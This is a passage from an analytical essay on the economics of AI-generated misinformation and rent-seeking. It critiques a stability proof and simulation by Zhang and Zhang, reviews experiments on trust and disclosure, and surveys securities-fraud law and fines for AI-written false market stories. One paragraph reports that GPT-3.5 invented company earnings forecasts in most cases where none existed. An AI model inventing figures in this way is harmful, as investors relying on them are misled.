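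If transparency is 0.6, rent-seekers do 0.1 of damage and AI repairs 0.1, so nothing changes. If it starts at 0.65, rent-seekers' effort is 0.175 and the damage is 0.0875. AI still repairs 0.1, so transparency rises to 0.6625. Its distance from the steady state of 0.6 has grown by a quarter, from 0.05 to 0.0625. That distance grows by another quarter every round, and transparency reaches 1 after ten rounds.

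If transparency starts at 0.55, it falls instead of rising. In the first round, effort is 0.225, the damage is 0.1125, and transparency falls to 0.5375. After 12 rounds, it is zero.

Putting the rent-seekers' choice into the equation for transparency gives

*S*(t+1) = 1.25*S*(t) − 0.15.

According to QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Dynamics in One Dimension*, a system of the form *x*(t+1) = *ax*(t) + *b* settles at its steady state from any starting point only if *a* is between −1 and 1. Here *a* is 1.25. In general *a* is 1 + βδ/(2*c*), so it is above 1, and the steady state is unstable, for any positive β, δ and *c*.

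The CORE Econ textbook chapter *Tipping points, instability, and lock-in* defines a tipping point as an unstable equilibrium on the boundary between two regions. It compares this to a ball balanced on top of a hill, which could stay there forever but will roll down either side after the slightest push. The chapter adds that economists can predict an equilibrium only if it is stable. An effort of 0.2 is therefore a poor forecast of how much rent-seeking this society will have. The society will end up with either none, once *S* reaches 1, or 0.5, once *S* reaches zero.

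Near the tipping point, random shocks decide the outcome. If transparency is at 0.65 and a shock lowers it by 0.1, the next round starts at 0.5625 instead of 0.6625. Information then becomes steadily less reliable unless another shock raises transparency again, even though nothing about AI or the rent-seekers has changed.

### Where the proofs go wrong

Zhang and Zhang sketch a proof that the steady state is stable. They consider a small deviation from it, which is the right approach, and then say the deviation will die out under typical conditions, such as when each extra unit of effort brings a rent-seeker less net benefit than the one before.

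That condition ensures that each rent-seeker has a best level of effort. It does not ensure that transparency returns to where it was, because this also depends on how effort responds to transparency. After a small deviation, the gap in the next round is the old gap multiplied by

1 − δ × (change in effort per unit of *S*).

In the worked example, effort falls by 0.5 for each unit that *S* rises, so the multiplier is 1 + 0.25. The gap would shrink only if effort increased with transparency. In Zhang and Zhang's formula for traditional rents, effort decreases with transparency, and they never say how the AI term changes.

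The paper also claims to prove that there is only one steady state, but its worked example has three. γ/δ is a single number, but limiting *S* to values between 0 and 1 adds a steady state at each end. At *S* = 1 nobody seeks rents and transparency cannot rise further, while at *S* = 0 it cannot fall further.

For some other parameter values, the paper's steady state does not exist. If γ is 0.3, it requires an effort of 0.6, but rent-seekers in the example never choose more than 0.5, so transparency rises to 1 from any starting point. The main text is more careful than the appendix, making the existence and uniqueness of *S*\* conditional on the parameters and the form of the AI term.

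### Why helpful policies look harmful

Good policies look bad if the tipping point is mistaken for the state where society settles. If AI gets better at helping people check information and γ rises from 0.1 to 0.15, the steady level of rent-seeking rises to 0.3 and *S*\* falls to 0.4. By contrast, Zhang and Zhang write that a higher γ tends to bring society closer to full transparency in the steady state.

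Their intuition about better AI is right, though, because a lower tipping point is better for society. A society that starts at 0.55 slides to zero if the tipping point is 0.6, but climbs to 1 if it is 0.4.

A tax also leaves *R*\* unchanged, because *R*\* = γ/δ does not contain the tax. If rent-seekers pay τ for each unit of effort, they stop adding effort when 2*R* = 1 − *S* − τ. In the original example, a tax of 0.1 lowers *S*\* from 0.6 to 0.5 and leaves *R*\* at 0.2. This contradicts the paper's proposition that a higher tax reduces the equilibrium level of rent-seeking.

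The proof of that proposition treats transparency as fixed. At *S* = 0.6, the tax cuts effort from 0.2 to 0.15. Less effort does less damage, so transparency rises to 0.625, which reduces effort again. This continues until no rent-seeking is left. The tax therefore works better than the proposition implies if transparency starts above 0.5, but it fails if transparency starts below that level.

Zhang and Zhang also suggest that regulation could reduce δ, so that each unit of rent-seeking does less damage. The table shows the effects of halving δ and of the other two policies, with φ and ψ set to 1.

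| | *R*\* | *S*\* | Society's loss at that point | Where *S* goes from 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.20 | Down to 0 |
| γ raised to 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | Up to 1 |
| Tax of 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 | Up to 1 |
| δ halved to 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.80 | Up to 1 |

With any of the three policies, the loss falls to zero in a society that starts at 0.55. That society would otherwise end with worthless information, an effort of 0.5 and a loss of 1.25 per round. Each policy increases the loss at *S*\*, so anyone who mistakenly believed that society settles there would reject all three.

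The correspondence principle links an equilibrium's stability to how it responds to changes in a model's parameters. Echenique's *Comparative Statics by Adaptive Dynamics and The Correspondence Principle* formalises the relation between where an equilibrium moves and how people reach it. If a model's steady state gets worse as AI improves, the modeller should check whether people would ever reach that state.

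Tipping points also affect how strong a policy should be and how long it should last. In the original example, a society that starts with transparency of 0.5 reaches zero in nine rounds. A tax of 0.05 lowers the tipping point only to 0.55, so transparency still falls to zero, but in 11 rounds. A tax of 0.2 lowers the tipping point to 0.4, and transparency rises above 0.64 after four rounds. Society is then past the original tipping point, so the regulator can abolish the tax and transparency will keep rising.

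Mauro (2004), in *The Persistence of Corruption and Slow Economic Growth*, came to a similar view of corruption. In one of his models, people divide their time between working and stealing from public funds. When many people steal, each thief is less likely to be caught, which makes stealing more attractive. A country can then be stuck with widespread corruption or have none, with a tipping point in between. Mauro concluded that ambitious reforms are more likely to work than gradual ones. He built on work from the early 1990s that had already found several possible equilibria in rent-seeking and corruption.

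Forgers will not declare their forgeries for tax, so the tax makes more sense as an expected fine. If rent-seekers care only about average profit, a one in ten chance of a fine of 1 per unit has the same effect as a tax of 0.1 per unit.

### What if fakes pay more where people trust?

The steady state would be stable if rent-seekers put in more effort as transparency rose. That could happen if fakes earn more where information is reliable, which is plausible because a forged study is worth little where nobody believes studies.

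Suppose the AI term is 2*RS*, so that the extra gain from fabrication is proportional to transparency. The total benefit becomes *R*(1 − *S*) + 2*RS*, or *R*(1 + *S*), and rent-seekers choose an effort of (1 + *S*)/2. Their effort is now at least 0.5 at every level of transparency, so γ has to be larger to offset it. With γ at 0.1, transparency falls to zero in four rounds even if it starts at 0.9.

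With γ at 0.35, the steady state has an effort of 0.7 and a transparency of 0.4. Transparency now follows

*S*(t+1) = 0.75*S*(t) + 0.1.

It falls to 0.475 if it starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.325 if it starts at 0.3. Its distance from this steady state shrinks by a quarter each round in both cases, so the steady state is stable.

A higher γ now improves transparency, as Zhang and Zhang expect. Raising γ from 0.35 to 0.4 increases steady transparency from 0.4 to 0.6. But it also increases rent-seeking from 0.7 to 0.8, because more reliable information gives fabricators more trust to exploit.

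The paper's proposition about the tax still fails. A tax of 0.1 first cuts effort from 0.7 to 0.65. Transparency then rises to 0.5, which makes fakes more profitable and brings effort back to 0.7. But the tax is worth having because it cuts society's loss from 0.85 to 0.74, entirely through better information. A regulator who judged the tax by the number of fakes would wrongly conclude that it had no long-run effect.

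It is not obvious that a higher *S* helps a fabricator, because Zhang and Zhang use it for more than one thing. In their appendix, *S* is the share of information that is true and verifiable, and a high value also helps readers recognise fakes. A fabricator benefits when readers trust what they see, but loses when they are good at spotting fakes.

Fabrication might therefore be most profitable at intermediate levels of transparency (*S*), where people trust information enough to act on it but cannot easily check it. An AI term of 5*RS*(1 − *S*) has this shape, since it is zero when *S* is 0 or 1. Rent-seekers then choose an effort of (1 − *S*)(1 + 5*S*)/2, which is highest when *S* is 0.4. If γ is 0.4, the steady level of effort is 0.8, which rent-seekers choose when *S* is 0.2 or 0.6.

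If transparency starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.4625 and eventually settles at 0.2, but if it starts at 0.7, it rises to 0.7625 and continues to 1. So 0.2 is a stable but bad state, and 0.6 is the tipping point above which society escapes it. Mauro's model of corruption can have the same structure. Zhang and Zhang's *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025), which followed a few months later, suggests that persistent pollution of this kind can push society into a similar "low-trust poverty trap".

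The version closest to reality depends on whether people fabricate more or less as information gets worse. The drop in trading after the Seeking Alpha scandal somewhat supports the stable version, because it must have reduced what the next paid article could earn. But firms probably withhold more data as information gets worse, because their private data are most valuable when nothing else can be trusted. A society with a lot of fabrication and withholding could have a stable point, a tipping point or both, and Zhang and Zhang's general conclusions do not establish which.

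### What the simulation does

Zhang and Zhang also simulated a fuller version of the model, in which 100 agents use generative AI to post fake content on a social media platform over 100 rounds. *R* is now the amount of fake content an agent posts, and *S* is the platform's transparency. The agents take future profits into account, and the program finds their strategies either by trial-and-error learning or by searching for a better choice close to the current one.

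The simulation adds penalties that are missing from the main equations. Each agent starts with a reputation of 1, which falls by 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the setting, each time the platform catches it posting fakes. Its gross earnings from fakes are multiplied by its reputation, so an agent that loses 0.2 each time earns nothing from them after being caught five times. A worse reputation also makes it more likely to be caught again. The agent also pays a fine when caught, and there may be a tax of 0.1 or 0.3 per unit of fake content.

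Each agent starts with a fake content level of about 1.0, which drops to almost zero between rounds 15 and 20. Transparency rises from about 0.3 to nearly 1, while society's loss falls close to zero. Most agents end up with similar strategies, but their reputations still differ widely. Zhang and Zhang conclude that "moderate yet effective" regulation and reputation mechanisms can quickly suppress rent-seeking.

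This outcome does not match the paper's formula. If transparency rises from 0.3 to nearly 1, γ must be above zero, because only γ and random shocks can raise transparency. The formula then gives a positive steady level of rent-seeking, but the simulated level is close to zero. The simulation resembles the good outcome in the tipping-point version, where nobody posts fakes and transparency cannot rise any further.

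The penalties largely explain why. Zhang and Zhang list basic detection rates of 20, 50 and 80 percent per round, and fines of 2 or 5 for each unit of fake content. The expected fine per unit therefore ranges from 0.4 to 4. In the worked example without an AI term, a unit of rent-seeking never earns more than 1. The expected fine is at least 1 in five of the six combinations, so fabrication would not be profitable in those cases even if transparency were zero. The mildest combination would lower the tipping point from 0.6 to 0.2, and the simulation starts above 0.2.

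With penalties like these, the disappearance of fakes is almost an assumption of the simulation. The penalties are also harsher than "moderate" suggests. Even at the lowest detection rate, a fabricator is caught once every five rounds on average, whereas Monsanto's part in writing the glyphosate review took 17 years to come out. The simulation cannot show that the penalties courts and regulators actually impose would be enough to make fakes disappear.

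The missing AI term could reverse the result. If the term were 2*RS* and γ were 0.35, an expected fine of 0.4 would raise the steady level of transparency from 0.4 to 0.8 but leave fabrication at 0.7. Without the formula used in the simulation, readers can't tell whether the fakes disappeared because regulation works or because AI-made fakes earned little to begin with.

The reputation penalty also depends on agents keeping the same identity for all 100 rounds, but real fabricators often change theirs. The operator in Bangladesh who generated false news with Claude went through 29 accounts, and the sites and bylines in other schemes were just as disposable. An agent that could return with a new name and a reputation of 1 would lose only the cost of setting up the new account, which AI has helped to reduce.

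### Tests that could not fail

To check whether their results were robust, Zhang and Zhang varied φ and ψ, the weights on wasted effort and unreliable information in society's loss. The amount of fake content barely changed, which they took as a sign of robustness. But neither weight affects what an agent earns or how transparency changes, so varying them could not have affected the agents' choices. Society's loss also stayed low, because both weights multiply numbers that were already close to zero.

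A more informative test would vary what agents respond to, such as the fine, the detection rate and the profit from fakes. The appendix describes runs with strong and weak regulation, and a baseline without reputation or discounting of future profits, but the results section discusses one general pattern and does not compare these groups. Readers therefore cannot tell how much regulation it took to eliminate the fakes, or whether the reputation penalty was needed.

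The simulation also includes a cost for wrongly removing true content, with error rates of 1, 5 and 10 percent. This cost counts towards society's loss but has no effect on transparency. That is hard to justify, because a platform that deletes one in ten true posts leaves its users less well informed. If the model included this effect, stricter enforcement could lower *S* directly, and the best policy might be milder.

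Transparency starts at 0.5 in the appendix, but in the results it rises from about 0.3. It might have fallen in the first round, when agents were posting the most fakes, or the reported run may have used a different setting. The discrepancy doesn't change the outcome of the worked example without penalties, because both values are below the tipping point. But if the tipping point were 0.4, a society starting at 0.5 would recover and one starting at 0.3 would collapse.

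None of the model's parameters comes from data. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that there are no large datasets on AI-driven rent-seeking, and say they based the main values on pilot studies. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), their later model of the market for online content, is more explicit. It gives formulas for its main relationships and a table that justifies each value by "stylized facts", such as AI costing about 5 percent as much as human labour.

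Doing the same for *S* would be difficult because a single number has to cover share prices, scientific papers and public comments. A society could have honest accounts and a corrupted scientific literature at the same time. Narrower measurements would be more realistic. For example, after a fraud is exposed in one market or journal, researchers could record whether the number of new fakes there rises or falls as readers become more suspicious. A fall would be evidence for a stable point, and a rise for a tipping point.

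## Who gains and who loses when readers trust less?

Suppose nine out of ten takeover reports are genuine, and fabricators then add nine fakes for every ten reports. That leaves nine genuine reports in every 19, so the genuine share falls from 90 percent to 47 percent. A reader who knows these shares but can't tell which reports are fake should believe each report about half as much as before. If she does, she won't be fooled on average. But companies with real bidders lose about half their credibility, even though they had no part in the fakes.

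In the takeover-rumour example, where the share is worth 100 without a bid and 120 with one, the new fakes lower the price that follows a report from 118 to about 109.50. Shareholders who sell on news of a genuine bid lose the difference. The company can help them by confirming the bid in an official announcement. Other honest people have no such channel. An unknown toxicologist with a sound study, for example, depends on readers to check it. Newcomers therefore lose more than established names, as honest amateurs did after the Seeking Alpha scandal.

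Readers can also become more suspicious than the facts justify. *Echoes of Doubt* reports an experiment with 897 Canadian adults, some of whom watched videos explaining how people can use generative AI to make political disinformation or art. The videos made them more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling real news from fake.

Trusting less can leave readers worse informed even though they fall for fewer fakes. Suppose a reader believes 80 percent of real articles and 40 percent of fake ones, and a warning lowers these figures to 70 and 30 percent. If 90 of the 100 articles she reads are real, she misjudges 18 real ones and four fakes before the warning. After it, she misjudges 27 real ones and three fakes, so her errors rise from 22 to 30.

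### Honest sellers who stop talking

Distrust also affects how much honest people disclose. In Grossman's example, a seller of apples labels his box truthfully because buyers assume an unlabelled box is nearly empty. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, by Bertomeu and colleagues, models what happens when some investors rely on an AI that makes errors. The AI never misses a company's announcement, but if the company has announced nothing, it produces a random, plausible figure that investors can't tell from a real one.

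For example, a box may hold anywhere from zero to 100 apples. Half of the buyers look for a label themselves, and the other half ask the AI. A seller with 30 apples who labels his box gets 30 from the first group. He gets only about 27 from the second, who allow for the chance that the AI made the number up. If he says nothing, the first group assumes the worst and pays 15, but the second sees a random number and pays 42 on average. He averages about 28.50 either way, so sellers with fewer than 30 apples keep quiet. (These figures correct a slip in the paper's pricing formula, which counts the probability of disclosure twice. The original formula gives a cut-off of 29.)

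The cut-off would be about 9 apples if only one buyer in ten used the AI, and 50 if all of them did. Sellers with plenty of apples still label their boxes, but they lose out because the others stay silent. When half of the buyers use the AI, a seller who truthfully announces 90 apples gets only 73 from them.

To check the assumption about errors, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for the 2020 earnings forecasts of 100 American companies. When a company had not issued a forecast, GPT-3.5 invented one 61.5 percent of the time. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, companies followed by at least one analyst with a technical background became less likely to issue forecasts, relative to other companies, by about a fifth of the average rate. Their analysts also reacted less to forecasts containing good news.

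This fits the model, but the link to AI is weak. The researchers did not observe who used ChatGPT. They assumed that analysts with technical training used it more, citing a survey in which 46 percent of workers with science and engineering degrees used generative AI at work, compared with 40 percent of those with business and economics degrees. That gap seems too small to explain a drop of a fifth in forecasts, so something else about these companies may have changed. Newer models that look up filings should also invent fewer figures. A fabricator who posts false figures about silent companies could still have a similar effect, though his errors would lean in whichever direction made him money.

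### Why careful readers lose too

People who report news for a living also have to decide how much accurate news to produce. In *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, Zhang and Zhang assume that AI can replace people in making low-quality content but can only assist them in making high-quality content. In their simulation, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can swap labour for AI, is 1.5 for low-quality content and 0.75 for high-quality content, and labour costs eight times as much as AI. If labour and AI have equal weight in both kinds of content, halving the price of AI makes low-quality content 41 percent cheaper to produce and high-quality content 22 percent cheaper.

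In Zhang and Zhang's model, a platform earns advertising income from both kinds of content and decides what to promote and remove. Readers can pay to check what they see. Zhang and Zhang conclude that society ends up with too much low-quality content, partly because its producers ignore the harm it does and the platform profits from attention. Readers also check too little, because checking, like correcting falsehoods, is a public good.

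In the simulation, low-quality content took up 57 percent of readers' attention when AI was most expensive and 95 percent when it was cheapest. The results are much less convincing as evidence that cheaper AI makes society worse off, though the paper presents them as strong support for that claim. The correlation between the price of AI and social welfare was only 0.167, so price explains less than 3 percent of the variation in welfare. If each of the 20 combinations of settings was run only once, a correlation that weak could easily be chance. The policy that reduced pollution most, from 0.774 to 0.596, also lowered the simulation's measure of trust, from 0.312 to 0.277.

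Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet offer a clearer account of how lies harm people who never believe them. In their model, publishers earn money from visits and can produce either truth or lies. Some readers recognise lies and skip them, while others can't tell the difference. If everyone else publishes the truth, a lie earns money only from the readers who can't tell. Assuming both groups value news equally, lying is then more profitable if those readers' share of the audience is larger than the ratio of a lie's cost to the truth's. If lies cost 40 percent as much as the truth, at least 60 percent of readers must be able to spot lies to keep them out.

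Once lies are profitable, their share of new content is

1 − [ω/(1 − ω) × θ/(1 − θ)]^(1/(1 − σ)),

where ω is the share of readers who can spot lies and θ is the relative cost of a lie. The third parameter, σ, is between 0 and 1 and describes how much more time people spend reading when there is more to read. Suppose 60 percent of readers can spot lies, and AI lowers the relative cost of a lie from 40 to 30 percent. If σ is 0.5, as in the paper's own illustrations, the share of lies goes from zero to 1 − (1.5 × 0.43)², or 59 percent.

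At the same time, the amount of new truthful content falls by 28 percent under the paper's illustrative values, with everything else held fixed. Lies take visits away from truthful reports, so some of that reporting is no longer profitable. Even readers who ignore every lie therefore have less to learn from. The loss can also compound, because reporters use existing knowledge to find out more, and in the worst case the stock of truthful information falls to zero.

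Accurate AI can reduce reporting too. If a chatbot gives readers the findings of a newspaper's investigation, they have less reason to visit the newspaper, which then earns less from the next investigation. With the same illustrative values and no lies, raising the share of reading time that goes through such intermediaries from 20 to 40 percent initially cuts new reporting by a quarter.

These results depend on how publishers earn their money. In the model, publishers earn it from advertising and have no reputations, so they can't lose readers' trust by lying or build it by being honest. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet acknowledge that reputation might matter a great deal. For instance, a newspaper that sells subscriptions might gain readers when people worry more about fakes.

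### An experiment at a German newspaper

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large and respected German daily. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 of its readers, 94 percent of them subscribers, took a short quiz. One group, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-generated. The other group saw similar pairs of real pictures and had to say which countries they came from.

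The AI quiz was so hard that people answered only 28 percent of the questions correctly, when guessing among the four options would have given 25 percent. Afterwards they were more concerned about misinformation than the other group, by 0.31 standard deviations. Their trust in news outlets and social media fell by about 0.05 standard deviations, though Campante and colleagues had reported a drop of 0.1 in their 2025 working paper. Trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself fell from 2.91 to about 2.89 on a scale that ends at 3, so these readers still trusted it almost completely.

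Over the next three days, they also visited its pages 2.5 percent more often than the other group, or about one extra visit every nine days. The difference shrank by more than half within three weeks. Only heavy readers visited more.

The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 2.9 percent of the group that took the AI quiz had cancelled, compared with 4.1 percent of the other group. The newspaper could link its records to only about 6,000 of the participants, so the difference is roughly 37 people, but it is statistically significant. Campante and colleagues estimate that keeping subscribers at this rate would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. The quiz did not change how much people said they were willing to pay for news. A survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no lasting effect on concern or trust.

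People can trust a newspaper less and still value it more if its competitors' reliability falls further. For example, the official's estimate of factory jobs starts with a variance of 1. Reading a good newspaper, whose report has a noise variance of 1, cuts that to 0.5, while reading a mediocre website, with a noise variance of 2, cuts it to 0.67. Suppose fakes then add 2 to the website's noise variance but only 0.5 to the newspaper's, because its editors catch most of them. The newspaper now leaves her with a variance of 0.6 and the website with 0.8, so the newspaper's advantage has grown from 0.17 to 0.2.

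The reader is worse off with either source, but the newspaper's advantage over the website has grown from 0.17 to 0.2, so it can charge her more for a less informative product. The extra income is partly a reward for careful editing and partly a rent that the fabricators have created. If the newspaper's editors caught no fakes, its noise variance would rise to 3 and its advantage would shrink to 0.05.

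The experiment is good evidence that a warning about AI doesn't necessarily drive readers away from a newspaper they already trust, but weak evidence about the wider public, since nearly all of the participants were paying subscribers. The warning also came from the newspaper itself, which may have made the paper look competent, and the number of fakes in circulation did not change. A local paper that had just published a fake expert could fare much worse. The AEA RCT Registry entry *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025) describes a larger trial at the same newspaper, planned for about 150,000 subscribers, in which one group received an article on how to spot fake videos. The entry gives no results.

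### The liar's dividend

Some people benefit from distrust without making any fakes. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that fakes give to people who want to deny something true. Suppose the takeover reports in the opening example were leaked memos, each showing that a manager had hidden a safety problem. When nine in ten memos are genuine, few readers will believe a manager who says his is forged. If only 47 percent are genuine, then as far as readers can tell, he is slightly more likely than not to be telling the truth.

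Readers learn nothing from a guilty manager's denial, because an innocent manager would also deny writing the memo. Other people's forgeries help the guilty manager by making readers sceptical. That scepticism also helps an innocent manager if someone forges a memo in his name. But there are now ten innocent managers with a memo to deny for every nine guilty ones, up from one.

The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested false denials in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They showed people reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Politicians who falsely called the story fake kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The denials worked against written reports, but hardly at all against video. They did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

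The video result may not last, because the experiments took place before convincing AI video was common. The text result matters more for companies, since the evidence against them is often an email or an internal report. But the experiments do not show that a company could fool investors or regulators in this way, because politicians have loyal supporters who want to believe them, whereas investors who wrongly believe a company's denial lose money.

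How easily a company can dismiss real evidence as fake also depends on how the evidence becomes public. Monsanto's emails about the glyphosate review emerged from a lawsuit, and a company that calls its own emails forgeries in court has to defend that claim under questioning. Monsanto could have dismissed the same emails much more easily if they had come from an anonymous account. The liar's dividend therefore does most harm to whistleblowers and customers, who often have only a screenshot to offer. The Chinese carmakers that blame bad publicity on paid attackers may already benefit from it when the complaints are genuine.

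### Can AI also make it harder to hide things?

AI can also help outsiders find information that companies would prefer them to miss. Li, Shen and colleagues (2024) note that language models may give ordinary investors cheap access to advanced financial analysis. In the transparency equation, γ represents this improvement.

*Generative AI and Information Asymmetry* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) models generative AI as an extra signal about something one side would like to hide. In the used-car example, a buyer without more information offers 6,500 for any car of that model, so the owner of one with a failing gearbox earns an information rent of 1,500. Suppose an AI tool reads a car's service records and correctly classifies it as sound or faulty 80 percent of the time. The buyer should then offer 7,400 for a car classified as sound and 5,600 for one classified as faulty. On average, the owner of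 a faulty car gets 5,960, so her information rent falls to 960, and the owner of a sound car gets 7,040, a gain of 540.

If owners of faulty cars can forge records that look like those of sound cars, the tool becomes useless and the rent returns to 1,500. Zhang and Zhang rule this out in their main model by assuming that nobody can tamper with the signals. In an extension they allow tampering, but show that a large enough fine or a high enough cost of tampering deters it. Their two accounts of AI, as a cure for hidden information and as a source of pollution, therefore differ mainly in how easily people can fake what the AI reads.

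Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, which provided a test with real documents. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies. During the ban, the analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between the prices at which people could buy and sell shares widened, which tends to happen when traders fear that others know more than they do.

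An earlier version of the study, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, reports that the gap widened most for companies with few institutional investors and little analyst coverage. Their share prices are also the easiest to move with a false story. Honest small companies may therefore benefit most from AI that reads their accounts, but also suffer most when people use AI to lie about them. A single month is a short test, though, and other events in Italy may have contributed to the changes.

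Companies also adapt their filings to machine readers. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao) reports that firms whose filings attract more machine readers make them easier for software to process and avoid words that algorithms score as negative. Even if these filings are true, a program that judges a company by its tone will learn less from them.

*Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* comes closest to weighing the benefits against the harm in one market. When companies with technically trained analysts issued forecasts after ChatGPT's launch, their share prices reflected news faster. But the companies issued fewer forecasts, and the researchers found no significant change in the total information in share prices. They warn that their data end in 2023 and may be too early to show the full effect.

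The best estimate of the net effect is therefore roughly zero for large American companies in ChatGPT's first year, and unknown for most other kinds of information. The Italian results suggest that AI helps when it reads documents that someone can be punished for falsifying, such as company accounts. There is no comparable evidence that it helps with online rumours, expert quotations or public comments, which are much easier to fake. Theoretical models show that the harm in these cases could be large, but the measured drop in trust among German newspaper readers was small and apparently temporary.

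## Can law, detection or verification stop it?

False news about a listed company is already illegal in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China, whether a person or a model wrote it. The law is much weaker on invented experts and paid public comments. Labels and AI detectors help less than they seem to, because they can show whether AI wrote a text but not whether the text is true. Older checks, such as phoning the bank named in a letter, often work better.

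### False market news

| Law | What the authorities have to prove | What they can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| US Rule 10b-5 | A false statement or scheme that matters to investors, connected with trading in securities, with intent to deceive or (in most courts) recklessness | That anyone believed it or lost money |
| Article 12 of the EU and UK Market Abuse Regulations | Spreading information likely to give a false signal about a price, by someone who knew or ought to have known it was false | Intent, or any trading |
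| UK Fraud Act 2006 | A dishonest false statement, made to gain money or cause a loss | That it fooled anyone |
| China's securities and futures laws | Making up or spreading false or misleading information that disrupts the market | That the person made a profit |

Two US Supreme Court decisions leave little room for blaming a model under Rule 10b-5. In *Janus* (2011) the court held that the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and over whether to publish it. A person who posts a model's article has that authority. In *Lorenzo* (2019) the court held that someone who knowingly passes on another person's false statement to defraud investors can break the rule too. (Investors who sue for damages, unlike the authorities, must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money.)

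Prosecutors can win a conviction even when a scheme fails. An American court convicted Jonathan Larmore of securities fraud and tender offer fraud, which covers false offers to buy out shareholders, although he made nothing from his fake bid for WeWork. He had bought hundreds of thousands of WeWork shares and tens of thousands of options before the bid, according to Investment Executive's *Fake tender offer fraudster sentenced to five years in prison*.

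The European rule is easier to break by accident. In February 2026 the FCA fined Richard Howson, a former chief executive of the failed construction company Carillion, £237,700 over overly optimistic announcements about its finances. FCA's *Primary Market Bulletin 62* (2026) explains that "ought to have known" is an objective test, based on what a reasonable person in the same position should have realised. The FCA found that Howson had been reckless, but the test does not require recklessness. Someone who asks a chatbot for news about a factory and posts the answer unchecked could therefore commit market manipulation without meaning to mislead anyone. The regulation allows for press freedom, so a journalist who repeats a false report in good faith has more protection.

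The FCA prosecuted Christopher Woolcott, who forged the bid for Touchstone Exploration, under more general laws. He pleaded guilty to one count of fraud by false representation and three of making a false instrument, according to the FCA's *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences*. These charges suit a scheme that fails early, because the fraud is complete once someone dishonestly makes the false statement. The Fraud Act also covers false statements submitted to a machine, so a forger whose statement reaches only a trading program would have no obvious defence on that ground.

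China has nearly identical bans for shares, in Article 56 of its Securities Law, and for futures, in Article 16 of its Futures and Derivatives Law. Sun Zheyuan, who published the soda ash stories, objected that his articles had not affected the market. The regulator answered that he had disrupted the normal spread of information in the futures market (安, 2026, *四川一男子2年前用AI编造“小作文”被追查*). That is much easier to prove than an effect on the price. This standard also gives officials a lot of discretion, and people may hesitate to pass on a report that is probably true but they cannot confirm.

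### "The AI wrote it"

Sun said he was not at fault, but he did not use AI as an excuse. The regulator replied that publishing several made-up articles without checking them showed clear intent.

Ban, who rewrote another account's false story about chip orders, told the Beijing regulator that an AI tool had generated his version from the earlier article, and that he had failed to check it but had not meant to mislead the market. 金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026) adds that he cited his tiny profit and his family's finances. The regulator rejected all of this. It said, according to 第一财经, that his version was more exaggerated and misleading than the original, and that someone running an account with some influence should have realised it would disrupt the market.

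The regulator fined Ban 250,000 yuan and Feng, who wrote the original, 200,000. The difference probably reflects Ban's exaggerations, since the regulator gave no sign that using AI made the offence more or less serious. Wang Yongfeng, who created a false policy story in 2023 by changing the key words in a real article, also had to pay 200,000 yuan (王, 2026, *重罚！用AI批量编造“小作文”获利八万五*).

Bai Yaohua, a lawyer, told 金融界 that a model is not a legal person, so its user is responsible for what it produces, and a court or regulator looks at what that user intended and did. Otherwise, a fabricator could escape punishment by having a model write the false article.

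### How likely does punishment have to be?

Sun made about 85,000 yuan. The regulator took that back and fined him another 400,000. Suppose a trader who cares only about average profit is considering the same scheme, and the chance of being caught is *p*. He expects to gain

85,000 × (1 − *p*) − 400,000 × *p*.

This is positive when *p* is below 85,000 / 485,000, or 17.5 percent, so the fine deters him only if the authorities catch more than about one in six such schemes.

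The delay weakens the fine's deterrent effect. Sun published in November 2023 and received his penalty in August 2026, two years and eight months later. If a trader pays 25 percent a year on his debts, losing money that far in the future matters to him only a little more than half as much as gaining the same amount today. The chance of being caught would then have to exceed about 32 percent for the fine to deter him. Sun complained that the investigation had taken too long. The regulator replied that it had discovered the offence within two years, as the law requires.

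Small offenders face much larger fines relative to their gains. Ban made 173.70 yuan, so a fine of 250,000 yuan should deter him even if the chance of being caught is only one in 1,400. According to 第一财经, the Securities Law sets a minimum fine of 200,000 yuan for anyone who gains less than that amount. Above it, the fine is one to ten times the gain, so the chance of being caught must be between 9 and 50 percent to deter offenders, depending on the multiple. The law should therefore most strongly deter people who earn very little from false stories, provided they know about it.

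Nobody knows the chance of being caught, because nobody can count the schemes that went unnoticed. China's securities regulator handled 19 cases of manipulation through false information and similar offences in 2025, according to gmt8press' *CSRC* (2026). Caixin's *China's Securities and Futures Crackdown Yields $2.2 Billion in Penalties* (2026) puts the total for all securities and futures violations at 701, so these cases were a small part of the regulator's work.

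If investigators can handle only 19 cases a year, AI can weaken deterrence by increasing the number of schemes, even if the law stays the same. With 100 schemes like Sun's a year, investigators would catch 19 percent, just enough to make the average scheme unprofitable. With 200, they would catch 9.5 percent, and the average scheme would be profitable. The labour AI saves each fabricator matters less. If writing the articles by hand had cost Sun 10,000 yuan, the chance of being caught needed to make the scheme unprofitable would have been 15.5 percent instead of 17.5.

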